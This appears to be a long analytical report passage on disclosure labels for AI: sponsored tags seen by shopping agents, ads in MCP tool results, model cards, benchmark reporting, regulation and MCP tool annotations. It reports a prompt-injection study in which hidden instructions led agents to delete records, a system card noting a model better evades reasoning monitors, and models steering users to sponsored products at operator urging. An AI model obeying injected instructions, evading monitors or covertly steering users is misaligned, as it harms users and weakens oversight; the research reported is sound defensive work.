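Advertisers usually pay for a better position as well as receiving a label, and position strongly affected the agents' choices. Estimates from Allouah and colleagues let us compare three options for the seller of a bottom-row product that an agent would choose 10% of the time. The seller can do nothing, buy a place in the top row with a "Sponsored" tag, or buy the same place without a tag. The figures below hold everything else fixed and ignore the product that moves down.

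| Agent | Bottom row, no payment | Top row, with tag | Top row, without tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10% | 24.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 19.8% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 10.8% | 13.5% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, an honestly tagged advertisement gains far more from its position than it loses from its tag. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tag cancels most of the benefit, and the seller may do better not to advertise. But with all three models, the seller does better by hiding the payment than by disclosing it, as long as nobody checks.

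Suppose the seller earns $10 per sale and 1,000 agents running GPT-4.1 visit the shop. Hiding the tag adds about 42 sales, worth $420. If an audit catches 2% of hidden advertisements, the sanction must be at least $20,580 to meet the deterrence condition. A large shop can avoid the problem by adding the tag itself, because it sold the position and knows who paid. It can't do this for payments it doesn't know about, such as a fee to a reviewer whose praise the agent also reads.

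Agents that distrust labelled advertising therefore give sellers a reason to pay for influence that looks independent. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) warns that agents may discount ordinary advertising labels while giving extra weight to signals that seem organic or authoritative. A secretly bought endorsement could be worth several times as much to a seller as an open advertisement.

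An agent may also treat advertising differently if its operator earns money from it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an experiment in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their operator gently encouraged them to. In the paper's own tests, a short request from the user cut such recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

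People who shop through a chatbot seem to care less about the label than agents do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When a chatbot actively promoted those titles, 61.2% of participants picked one. With a warning beforehand and a visible "Sponsored" label, 55.5% still did, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers instead told the chatbot to hide its intentions, only 40.7% picked a sponsored title, probably because the chatbot had to promote the books less forcefully. Open promotion sold more sponsored books than covert promotion in this experiment, so a shop with human customers might lose little by being honest.

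### Advertisements in tool results

Some developers now put advertisements into the answers that their tools return to AI agents. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for these advertisements in November 2026 on 101,363 publicly accessible servers that use the Model Context Protocol, and reported the results in *Ads for Agents*. Only 579 servers (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 returned advertisements when the researchers called their tools. The study excluded servers that require a login, so the true number is probably higher.

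Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements these 226 servers returned had an explicit sponsorship label. The researchers also checked whether each advertisement named the advertiser, explained why the user was seeing it, stated the commercial relationship and stood apart from ordinary results. They found neither a label nor any of these in 42.2% of the advertisements. About 65% of the links hid their destination, mostly behind a redirect on the server operator's own site. Many of the advertisements were affiliate links, and an operator may earn a commission on a result that it would have returned anyway.

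The operators inserted at least 54% of the advertisements themselves, so no single shop or advertising network can label most of them the way YouTube does in its Shopping programme. Even an honest label may not reach the user, because the agent's model receives it as text and can drop it when writing an answer.

Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard field that would mark each paid item and give its advertiser, the reason it was selected and where its link leads. The application could show this information directly to the user, whatever the model wrote. The operator would still fill in the field, and would have a reason to leave it empty if it expected agents to avoid sponsored items. But affiliate links often contain the code that identifies who earns the commission, so applications and tool directories could easily detect some false declarations by looking for such codes in results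 declared unpaid.

### People who admit to using AI

People trust someone less when that person discloses using AI, according to experiments by Schilke and Reimann (2025) in *The Transparency Dilemma*. The tasks ranged from writing messages to analysis and art, and the people being judged included managers, employees and professors. The loss of trust was consistent across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, as the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports. Making disclosure compulsory did not remove it.

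According to the University of Arizona, the researchers also found that trust falls even further if someone else later reveals the use of AI. This gives people a reason to be honest only if exposure is likely enough. For example, if disclosure would lower a client's trust in a designer by 10 points and exposure would lower it by 20, staying silent preserves more trust on average when the chance of exposure is below 50%.

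Creators of online content face the same choice. In interviews for LeeYouk (2026), *Unspectacular Feed*, one creator of a finance magazine on Instagram described using AI to extend pictures to fit the page. The creator had not disclosed this, partly because the change seemed minor, and worried that viewers would see an AI label, assume that AI had made the entire post and scroll past. Using the same label for small edits and wholly invented pictures penalises small edits too heavily, which discourages people who made only small edits from using it.

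Labels can also mislead people about posts that lack them. LeeYouk cites an experiment in which labels made participants less likely to believe false claims with AI-made pictures. But the labels also made them more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI pictures. Participants apparently thought the label was about whether the claim was true, when it described only the picture.

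### Signed records of where a picture came from

Platforms can rely less on the uploader if the software that makes a picture also marks it. The best-known standard for this is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera, editing program or AI generator that supports it attaches a signed record of how the file was made. The signature reveals whether anyone has since altered the record, but it doesn't establish that the picture matches its caption.

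The record is easy to lose, because a screenshot produces a new file without it and platforms often delete it. LeeYouk summarises a recent audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded test files with standard AI markings to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61% of them and commonly removed the markings after upload. The auditors also collected posts on politically or socially sensitive subjects that experts had identified as deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings). The platforms had labelled only 33% of these.

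A missing record is therefore weak evidence of whether AI made a picture. The picture may come from an ordinary camera without C2PA or a generator that adds no record, or someone may have removed the record. Invisible watermarks, such as Google's SynthID, are part of the image itself, so they survive more kinds of copying, but manipulating the picture can damage them.

Signed records are more useful to a photographer who wants to prove that a picture is real. "This camera took this picture" is a permissive claim, and the photographer has an incentive to preserve the evidence for it. A forger would have to obtain a trusted signing key or trick a real camera, for example by photographing a screen. If nearly all cameras signed their pictures and platforms kept the records, viewers could reasonably be suspicious of an unsigned news photograph. At present, viewers who rejected unsigned photographs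 would reject most genuine ones.

### What the EU and China require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way, with an exception for standard edits. It also requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for works that are evidently artistic or satirical. The Act set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to comply with the marking rule. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

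China's labelling rules have been in force since 1 September 2025 and give platforms a larger role. Generators must add a hidden mark to the file's metadata and, for many kinds of content, a visible label. Platforms must check what people upload. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-made, the platform must tell viewers. If there is no such metadata but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-made. If it finds neither but detects other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-made. The rules also forbid maliciously deleting, altering or forging the marks.

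In China, a company that runs an AI generator may give a user a file without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling. The company must keep a record of the request for at least six months. Labelling then depends on the user's honesty again, but investigators can find out from the record who received the unlabelled file.

Both systems place the first duty to mark content on the maker of the generator, which loses less from a label than the person who wants a particular post to succeed. A company that marks everything could still lose customers to one that doesn't, so the duty has to cover every company. The duty is hardest to enforce against people who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, because they can remove the step that adds the mark.

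## Model cards and system cards

AI developers also publish model cards, which describe what a trained model is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. A system card covers a whole product, such as a chatbot with its safeguards, though developers often use the two names interchangeably. Agent cards have a similar name but describe services rather than models.

Developers write their own model cards and system cards. Customers read them to choose a model, programmers to decide what to build on, and regulators to judge risk. A good test result in a card works as a permissive label, and an admitted weakness works as a restrictive one.

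A developer can mislead readers by omitting information, such as a test the model failed, by publishing only the most flattering of several true results, or by making a false statement. Researchers have counted omissions in tens of thousands of cards but have rarely checked whether the statements in them are true.

### From two pages to 28,000 words

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a one- to two-page record with nine sections: the model's basic details, its intended uses, factors that might affect its performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The researchers were concerned that average scores can hide serious failures, so they asked developers to report results separately for different groups of people. Commercial face recognition, for instance, made far more errors on darker-skinned women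 than on other people. A system that is right 99% of the time for 90% of its users and 59% of the time for the rest still has an average accuracy of 95%.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. It suggested that developers would benefit from cards because users could see which model suited their purpose.

Cards for the most advanced models have become much longer and focus more on danger. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that compares 28 recent cards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested its ChatGPT Agent for fairness, hallucination, hacking ability, help with weapons of mass destruction, and capacity to act without supervision.

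### What developers leave out

The largest study of omissions, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), used October 2022 data on 74,970 models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, although these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in. About 74% of the cards described the model's training, but only 17.4% had a section on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Because most cards had no evaluation section, readers couldn't treat a missing one as a sign of a bad model.

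Only 2% of the cards covered environmental impact, and software had apparently generated 85% of those sections. As with YouTube's commission tags, disclosure was easier to get when the person promoting the product didn't have to write it.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a card attracts users. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each, and compared downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads of the models with new cards rose moderately. This gives developers a reason to write a card, but the experiment can't show whether a frank section on limitations raises or lowers downloads.

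In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found model cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 75% of the 500 had cards that mentioned at least one safety topic. But many safety sections contained only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", which a developer can write about any language model without testing it.

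Among the models Chae and colleagues studied, the more popular ones did not have fuller safety documentation. The developer's identity predicted how full the documentation was much better than popularity did. Liang and colleagues had found that the 100 most popular cards were more complete than the average card. The two results are compatible because Chae and colleagues studied only models that were already popular. Once a model is well known, its developer may have little to gain from documenting it more fully.

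Big companies also leave out a lot. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of information, using reports the companies submitted or material the researchers gathered. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Changes to the index could explain much of this fall, since it added new companies and questions and, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), made several requirements stricter. But some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not, even though its overall score was among the highest.

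The scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a very high one.

The gaps are wider for AI agents. Staufer and colleagues looked for public answers to eight safety questions about each of 30 widely used agents, and found no information for 135 of the 240 answers. Developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests. Most of the agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, whose developer may have published a long card for it. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, and only four agents had their own system card. A customer who relies on the underlying model's card could therefore be reading about tests of a different system.

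### Licence labels

A model's page on Hugging Face also shows a licence label, such as "MIT" or "Apache-2.0", which the developer enters in the model card. Both licences let anyone reuse and modify the model, as long as they pass on the licence text and any copyright notice.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether models and datasets with these labels, or the similar BSD label, came with the required documents. The licence text was missing from 95.8% of 4,077 models and 96.5% of 1,015 datasets. Without this text, users may not have the legal rights the label implies. Most of these omissions are probably careless, since adding the text takes a minute and a developer gains nothing by leaving it out. The label may still match what the developer intended.

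Some application developers benefit from the wrong label. A company might build an application on a model whose licence forbids certain uses, then release it under the MIT licence, which forbids none. This makes the application more attractive, but the company has granted rights it didn't have. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of the links traced from a model to an application dropped restrictive terms in this way. Many of these developers may never have read the original licence. Anyone can find such a conflict by comparing the two licences, and the researchers built a program that could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications.

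### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the result. That run used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize's figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

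Both scores are accurate, and a developer could put either on a model card. A score from an adapted set-up can be the fairer guide for customers who will use the model with similar software, but it is a poor basis for comparing companies. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up. A buyer who saw 100% beside 79% would think OpenAI's model was well ahead, but on the standard set-up it was almost nine points behind.

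People also tend to leave out the details of a test when they repeat the score. Free Systems' summary of the earlier GPT-6 Astra gives its ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9 and briefly describes the test, but doesn't mention the set-up.

A developer can raise its published score just by trying more set-ups and reporting the best result. If a model's scores across set-ups are normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, a developer that tries five set-ups will report about 76 on average, and one that tries 20 will report about 79. A reader who knew the number of attempts could allow for this, but a card can omit that number and still contain no false statements.

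Scores can also mislead when a model has seen the test questions in training. If a quarter of the questions were in the training data and the model gets all of those right, it can score 70% while answering only 60% of the new questions correctly. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

A standard set-up prevents some selective reporting because the developer doesn't choose it, but only if readers insist on seeing the standard score.

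### Tests by outsiders

An outside tester can check a claim without relying on the developer's choice of results. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute still concluded that the result supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk.

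"Critical" is mainly a restrictive label, because it makes tighter controls more likely. Readers therefore had good reason to believe it even before the institute's test, although the rating also serves as advertising for the models' capabilities. Outside tests are more valuable for checking reassuring claims, such as the claim that a model's safeguards stop criminals from using its hacking skills. A test with the safeguards off can't establish this claim.

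Few developers have this kind of evidence. Staufer and colleagues found documented outside testing for only three of the 30 agents: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. Wan and colleagues report that only some companies let outsiders assess their models before release. A developer that chooses its own testers can also limit what they see, or hire testers as lenient as TRUSTe was with websites.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns of a shortage of organisations able to audit the most advanced AI companies, but notes that test laboratories for other products developed once there was enough demand.

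### Penalties for false statements

California's SB 53 regulates some of the statements in these cards. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) reports that the bill was signed, with effect from 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a report with each new model, and a model card or system card can serve as that report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

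The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A misleading score on a test like ARC-AGI-3 would generally fall outside this ban, though ordinary consumer law might cover it. The law also exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, which protects honest companies that make mistakes but makes violations harder to prove.

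Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million. For a company that gains $20 million by releasing a model sooner, a single $1 million penalty satisfies the deterrence condition only if the chance of detection is at least 95%. With a $10 million penalty, a 67% chance would be enough. A company could face several penalties at once, and it might lose more from damage to its reputation than from the fines.

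According to another California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill required annual outside audits from 2030. The final law does not, but it does protect employees who report violations. This could make violations considerably more likely to be detected, because employees may know about test results that their company left out of a card.

The state can also investigate by subpoena. In September 2026 California's attorney general served one on OpenAI over incidents involving its models, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). That investigation concerns the company's conduct and its models' behaviour, but officials could also check a card against documents obtained by subpoena. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law,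 SB 53, did not cover a hack by OpenAI's AI, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote it, considers this a mistake.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, supports California's approach of letting companies design their own safety practices while officials check their claims, and concludes that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Two people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and a third has joined the state agency that receives incident reports under SB 53.

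The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. A large provider of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, the same maximum as under the Act's labelling rules. This includes fines for giving misleading information in response to a request from the European Commission. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. If a false statement were worth €20 million to that company, a 6.25% chance of detection would be enough to deter it, assuming the Commission imposed the full fine. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine these providers.

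A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it promise to document their models. For the most powerful models, they also promise to submit a safety report and, with some exceptions, to use independent outside evaluators. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on transparency than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

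Much of the code's documentation goes to regulators and business customers instead of the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a wider trend in this direction across legislation and voluntary commitments. A regulator can demand evidence that a public card would not include, but customers still have to choose a model using what the developer publishes.

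### Mandatory testing and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading AI companies, with evaluators working inside those companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

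*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller competitors. The concern is reasonable, because testing has fixed costs. A $5 million audit would cost 0.05% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $50 million. Limiting the rules to the leading companies would reduce this problem, but a newcomer would still face the cost as it caught up.

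Amodei's support for testing is weak evidence of motive. A company with good safety practices would want tests that its careless rivals would fail, but a company that mainly wanted to burden those rivals might want them too. The details of the law matter more, especially who chooses and pays the testers, and whether they can publish bad results without the company's consent. Mandatory testing would at least stop companies from avoiding scrutiny by not inviting evaluators.

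California may take up part of the idea with the proposed Assure Act, which would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026). The bill would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models.

### Why developers publish bad news

Developers do publish findings that embarrass them. OpenAI disclosed in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

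OpenAI and others published system cards well before SB 53 took effect, so legal duties can't explain how the practice began. According to the law's preamble, major developers had also already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law may now discourage developers from stopping.

Concern for reputation fits more of the evidence. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can discover many of its faults, and a company looks worse if it appears to have hidden them. Companies worried about this would be more open about things outsiders can test than about things they can't, and Wan and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Companies usually disclosed some results on their models' abilities and risks, but most said little about training data, computing power or how people used their products. They may also say little about training data because listing their sources could help copyright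 holders sue them. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright lawsuit.

Customers can add to the pressure. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM and Writer, scored much higher on the index than those that sell mainly to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions before they buy. On Hugging Face, downloads and documentation are not correlated, which suggests that users of free models exert less pressure.

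Developers and readers also share some interests. A company doesn't want customers to use its model for tasks at which the model fails dangerously, because the company may get the blame. It may also want governments and rival companies to prepare for a danger it has found. But the same interests should lead the makers of agents to publish safety results, and most don't. Shared interests seem to be a weaker motive than reputation, or at least too weak to overcome the cost of testing and the fear of looking worse than competitors.

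Leaders of AI companies often promise openness. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the company wants to be "extremely transparent", and Amodei writing that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Ritchie suggests that they start by publishing the computing power used to train each model, a figure the companies already have and could release immediately.

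## Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are optional labels that describe a tool's safety with at most four true-or-false values. The tool's developer fills them in, and nothing in the protocol checks them against the tool's code. An application may act on these values without showing them to anyone.

### How a host learns about a tool

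A *host* is the AI application that a person uses, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. It connects to servers, which are programs that offer tools. The host asks a server what tools it has, and the server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, the inputs it accepts and any annotations. Leaving out the inputs, an entry might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "delete_file",
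  "description": "Delete a file from the project folder",
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The host's language model reads the descriptions and picks a tool. The host then sends the call to the server, either immediately or after asking the user. The model can't see the tool's code, so it has to rely on what the server reports.

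The protocol's latest revision, dated 28 July 2026, removes the introductory exchange between hosts and servers, so a host can request the list of tools immediately, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server may change its list over time and may offer different tools to users with different permissions. An auditor using one account may therefore see different tools, with different labels, from those another user sees.

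### The four hints

Annotations have been part of the protocol since March 2025. They consist of an optional display title and four hints. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog gives the hints' defaults and examples of how a host might use them.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Permissive value | What a host may do if it believes the permissive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | false | true | Skip the confirmation prompt |
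| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true | false | Skip the warning |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | false | true | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties | true | false | Examine the output less closely |

The second hint, destructiveHint, matters only for tools that aren't read-only. A tool that adds a row to a spreadsheet changes the data without destroying any, so its developer can truthfully set the hint to false.

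The third hint, which marks a tool as idempotent, matters when a call fails. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before the answer arrives. The host can safely send the request again if the payment tool is idempotent, but if the label is false, the agent may pay twice. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, point out that the hint is also less useful than it looks, because it doesn't supply a reference number that would let the server recognise the second request as a repeat.

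The fourth hint concerns what a tool brings back from outside. A web search, for example, can return text in which an attacker has hidden instructions for the agent, a technique called prompt injection. Two honest developers could label the same tool differently, because one may count anything beyond the company's network as outside and the other anything beyond the user's own computer.

### The dispute over flags that nobody can trust

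Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wrote in his review of the original proposal that the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but he wondered how a client would use "this flag knowing that it's not trustable". (A client is the part of a host that talks to a server, though people often use the word for the whole host.) Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the title.

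As a compromise, the specification made every annotation a hint, required hosts to distrust hints by default, and let each host decide how much weight to give them. The July 2026 revision still requires clients to consider annotations "untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The documentation for the official C# toolkit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is closer to Hosmer's position. It advises clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

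The rule depends on how a host decides which servers to trust. A host can't rely on the name a server gives itself, because the protocol doesn't guarantee that names are unique. According to the blog post, most hosts simply trust every installed server. This removes much of the rule's protection, since a malicious server counts as trusted once somebody has been persuaded to install it.

### Which values need trust

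All four defaults are restrictive. A host that follows them treats an unannotated tool as one that may change things, destroy data, do further harm if called again, and return text from outside sources. A developer can therefore change how such a host treats a tool only by declaring one of the four permissive values.

A cautious host would therefore lose nothing under Hosmer's proposal. If it ignores all hints from an unknown server, it falls back on the defaults, which are the same as the restrictive values it ignored. A host that lets unannotated tools run freely would lose useful information, because it would ignore an unknown server's "destructiveHint: true", which is a believable warning.

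Server operators gain more from falsifying some hints than others. They gain most by falsely marking a tool as read-only, because this can remove the confirmation prompt. Falsely marking a tool as closed-world helps an operator who wants to slip instructions into its output. Falsely marking a tool as idempotent brings little benefit, except perhaps to a seller who charges for each call, so most false values of that hint are probably mistakes.

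Honest developers can also be tempted to label a tool read-only too readily. A March 2026 version of the blog post, on a preview site of Model Context Protocol (2026), reports that the coding assistant Claude Code runs read-only tools in parallel and starts them about twice as fast. The developer of a search tool that also logs queries therefore has some reason to decide that logging doesn't count as a change.

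### Whether hosts honour the defaults

The cautious defaults are meant to give developers a reason to annotate their tools. If a developer doesn't annotate a harmless search tool, its users should face a confirmation prompt at every search, which should soon lead the developer to add the annotation. But this works only if hosts treat unannotated tools as dangerous.

Some clients act on these annotations. VS Code's Copilot asks for confirmation before running any tool not marked read-only, and ChatGPT's developer mode puts a "WRITE" badge on unannotated tools. In *MCP plugin*, a request to the makers of the content-management system Payload, a user asked for a way to add hints because claude.ai uses them to group tools and decide when to ask for confirmation. But in *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers complained that ChatGPT showed the "write" badge and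 asked for approval even though they had marked their tools read-only.

Most open-source hosts don't ask the user to confirm tool calls. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, used AI coding agents to trace what 41 popular open-source hosts do by default when a model calls an ordinary MCP tool. The hosts were 25 finished applications and 16 toolkits for building agents.

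| Default behaviour | Number of hosts |
|---|---|
| Run the tool without asking | 32 |
| Ask before ordinary calls | 7 |
| Decide from the annotations | 1 (Codex CLI) |
| Let a language model decide | 1 (Qwen Code) |

On 39 of these hosts, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing, because the host either requested approval regardless of the label or never requested it. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined a larger sample of 1,723 applications on GitHub and found code for a blocking approval step in only 37.2%. A fifth of the applications had neither an approval step nor a way for users to restrict which tools were enabled.

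A false claim of safety is useful only on hosts where the hints affect whether the user is asked to approve a call. It makes no difference on hosts that always ask or never ask. Apart from Qwen Code, where a model decides whether to ask, only VS Code and Codex CLI use the hints this way, out of 41 hosts. VS Code asks before most calls but not for tools marked read-only. Codex CLI skips the prompt if a tool is marked non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world, but requiring two values instead of one doesn't make lying any harder.

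The count may understate how much hints matter, because it gives an obscure host the same weight as VS Code and excludes closed-source products such as ChatGPT. Still, a developer who leaves out the hints will often see no effect.

Yao and colleagues also tested a truthful label. They built a server whose note-deleting tool was correctly marked destructive, and asked agents to delete one note. The coding assistant opencode and four toolkits deleted it without asking for confirmation. The researchers then hid an instruction in the list of notes telling the agent to delete some tax records too. Across 400 runs with five low-cost models on the four toolkits, the models attempted this deletion 180 times, and every attempt succeeded. The label would have justified asking for confirmation, but none of the toolkits was set up to do so.

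Many server developers leave it to the host to confirm destructive tool calls. One server for the mapping program QGIS has its own confirmation step turned off by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of the destructive tools in a large part of MCP's official public server registry have no server-side confirmation step.

### How many tools carry hints

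Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 of the registry's servers that run on the user's computer and come from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The 195 that started and responded offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. The rate was 41.5% in a hand-picked set of well-known servers, so studies of popular servers underestimate how often tools lack annotations.

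Afsar found that 72 of the 194 servers with at least one tool had annotations on every tool, and the other 122 had none. Annotation therefore seems to depend on the developer's habits or software, so a missing label is weak evidence about a particular tool. Until May 2026, even the protocol's own example server had annotations on only one of its 18 tools, according to *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026), the change that added the rest.

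Afsar's sample excludes servers that run only on their developers' machines and are accessed remotely, which made up 49.7% of the registry in August 2026. Trofimov and Novikov covered this group in a census of 98,291 tools on 4,838 remote servers. They found that 26.0% of the tools had no annotations. But one publisher, Pipeworx, supplied 45% of the tools and set all four hints on each of them. Among the other publishers' tools, 47.2% had no annotations.

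The most common combination of values in the census was read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. Pipeworx used it as a template, so it appeared on 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% of those from other publishers. The labels may well be accurate if Pipeworx's tools mostly look things up. But when a developer applies one template to thousands of tools, much as websites copied P3P codes, the labels are weak evidence that anyone considered each tool separately.

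Developers labeled only 3.1% of the tools in the census as potentially destructive, and at least 52.8% as read-only. In 40 repositories that Yao and colleagues examined in full, about 21% of the tools were destructive. They studied a different population and defined "destructive" broadly, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many destructive tools carry no warning.

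### Whether the labels are true

None of these counts shows whether the hints are accurate, since neither Afsar nor Trofimov and Novikov compared them with what the tools do. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared tools' descriptions, rather than their hints, with their code. Their program, DCIChecker, collects a tool's description and code, then asks a language model once whether the two agree and once whether they conflict, because the wording of the question affects the answer. If the two answers contradict each other, a third request decides between them.

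DCIChecker found inconsistencies in 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%), and 775 of the 2,214 servers (35%) had at least one such tool. In a manual check, the researchers found that 8 of 200 flagged tools were consistent and 5 of 200 cleared tools were inconsistent. Because the program cleared about nine times as many tools as it flagged, missed inconsistencies affect the total more than false alarms do. These error rates imply that about 2,300 tools, or 11.8%, are inconsistent.

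The most common fault, at 35.4% of cases, was overclaiming, where a tool's description included something its code didn't do. One tool for placing orders on an exchange was described as requiring the user's approval for each order, but its code submitted orders directly. Another 24.8% of cases involved undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere.

Developers may overclaim because they want agents to choose their tools, but Shi and colleagues suggest that many descriptions list features the developer intended to add, and others may be out of date. Just 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the faults, which points to the habits of particular developers.

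These results measure the accuracy of tool descriptions, not hints. DCIChecker read each tool's name, inputs and description, and a tool can be accurately described but wrongly marked read-only, or the reverse. The finding most relevant to the hints is that about 2.5% of all the tools had undeclared side effects. Only some of those side effects would contradict a read-only hint, and the study didn't record which tools had one.

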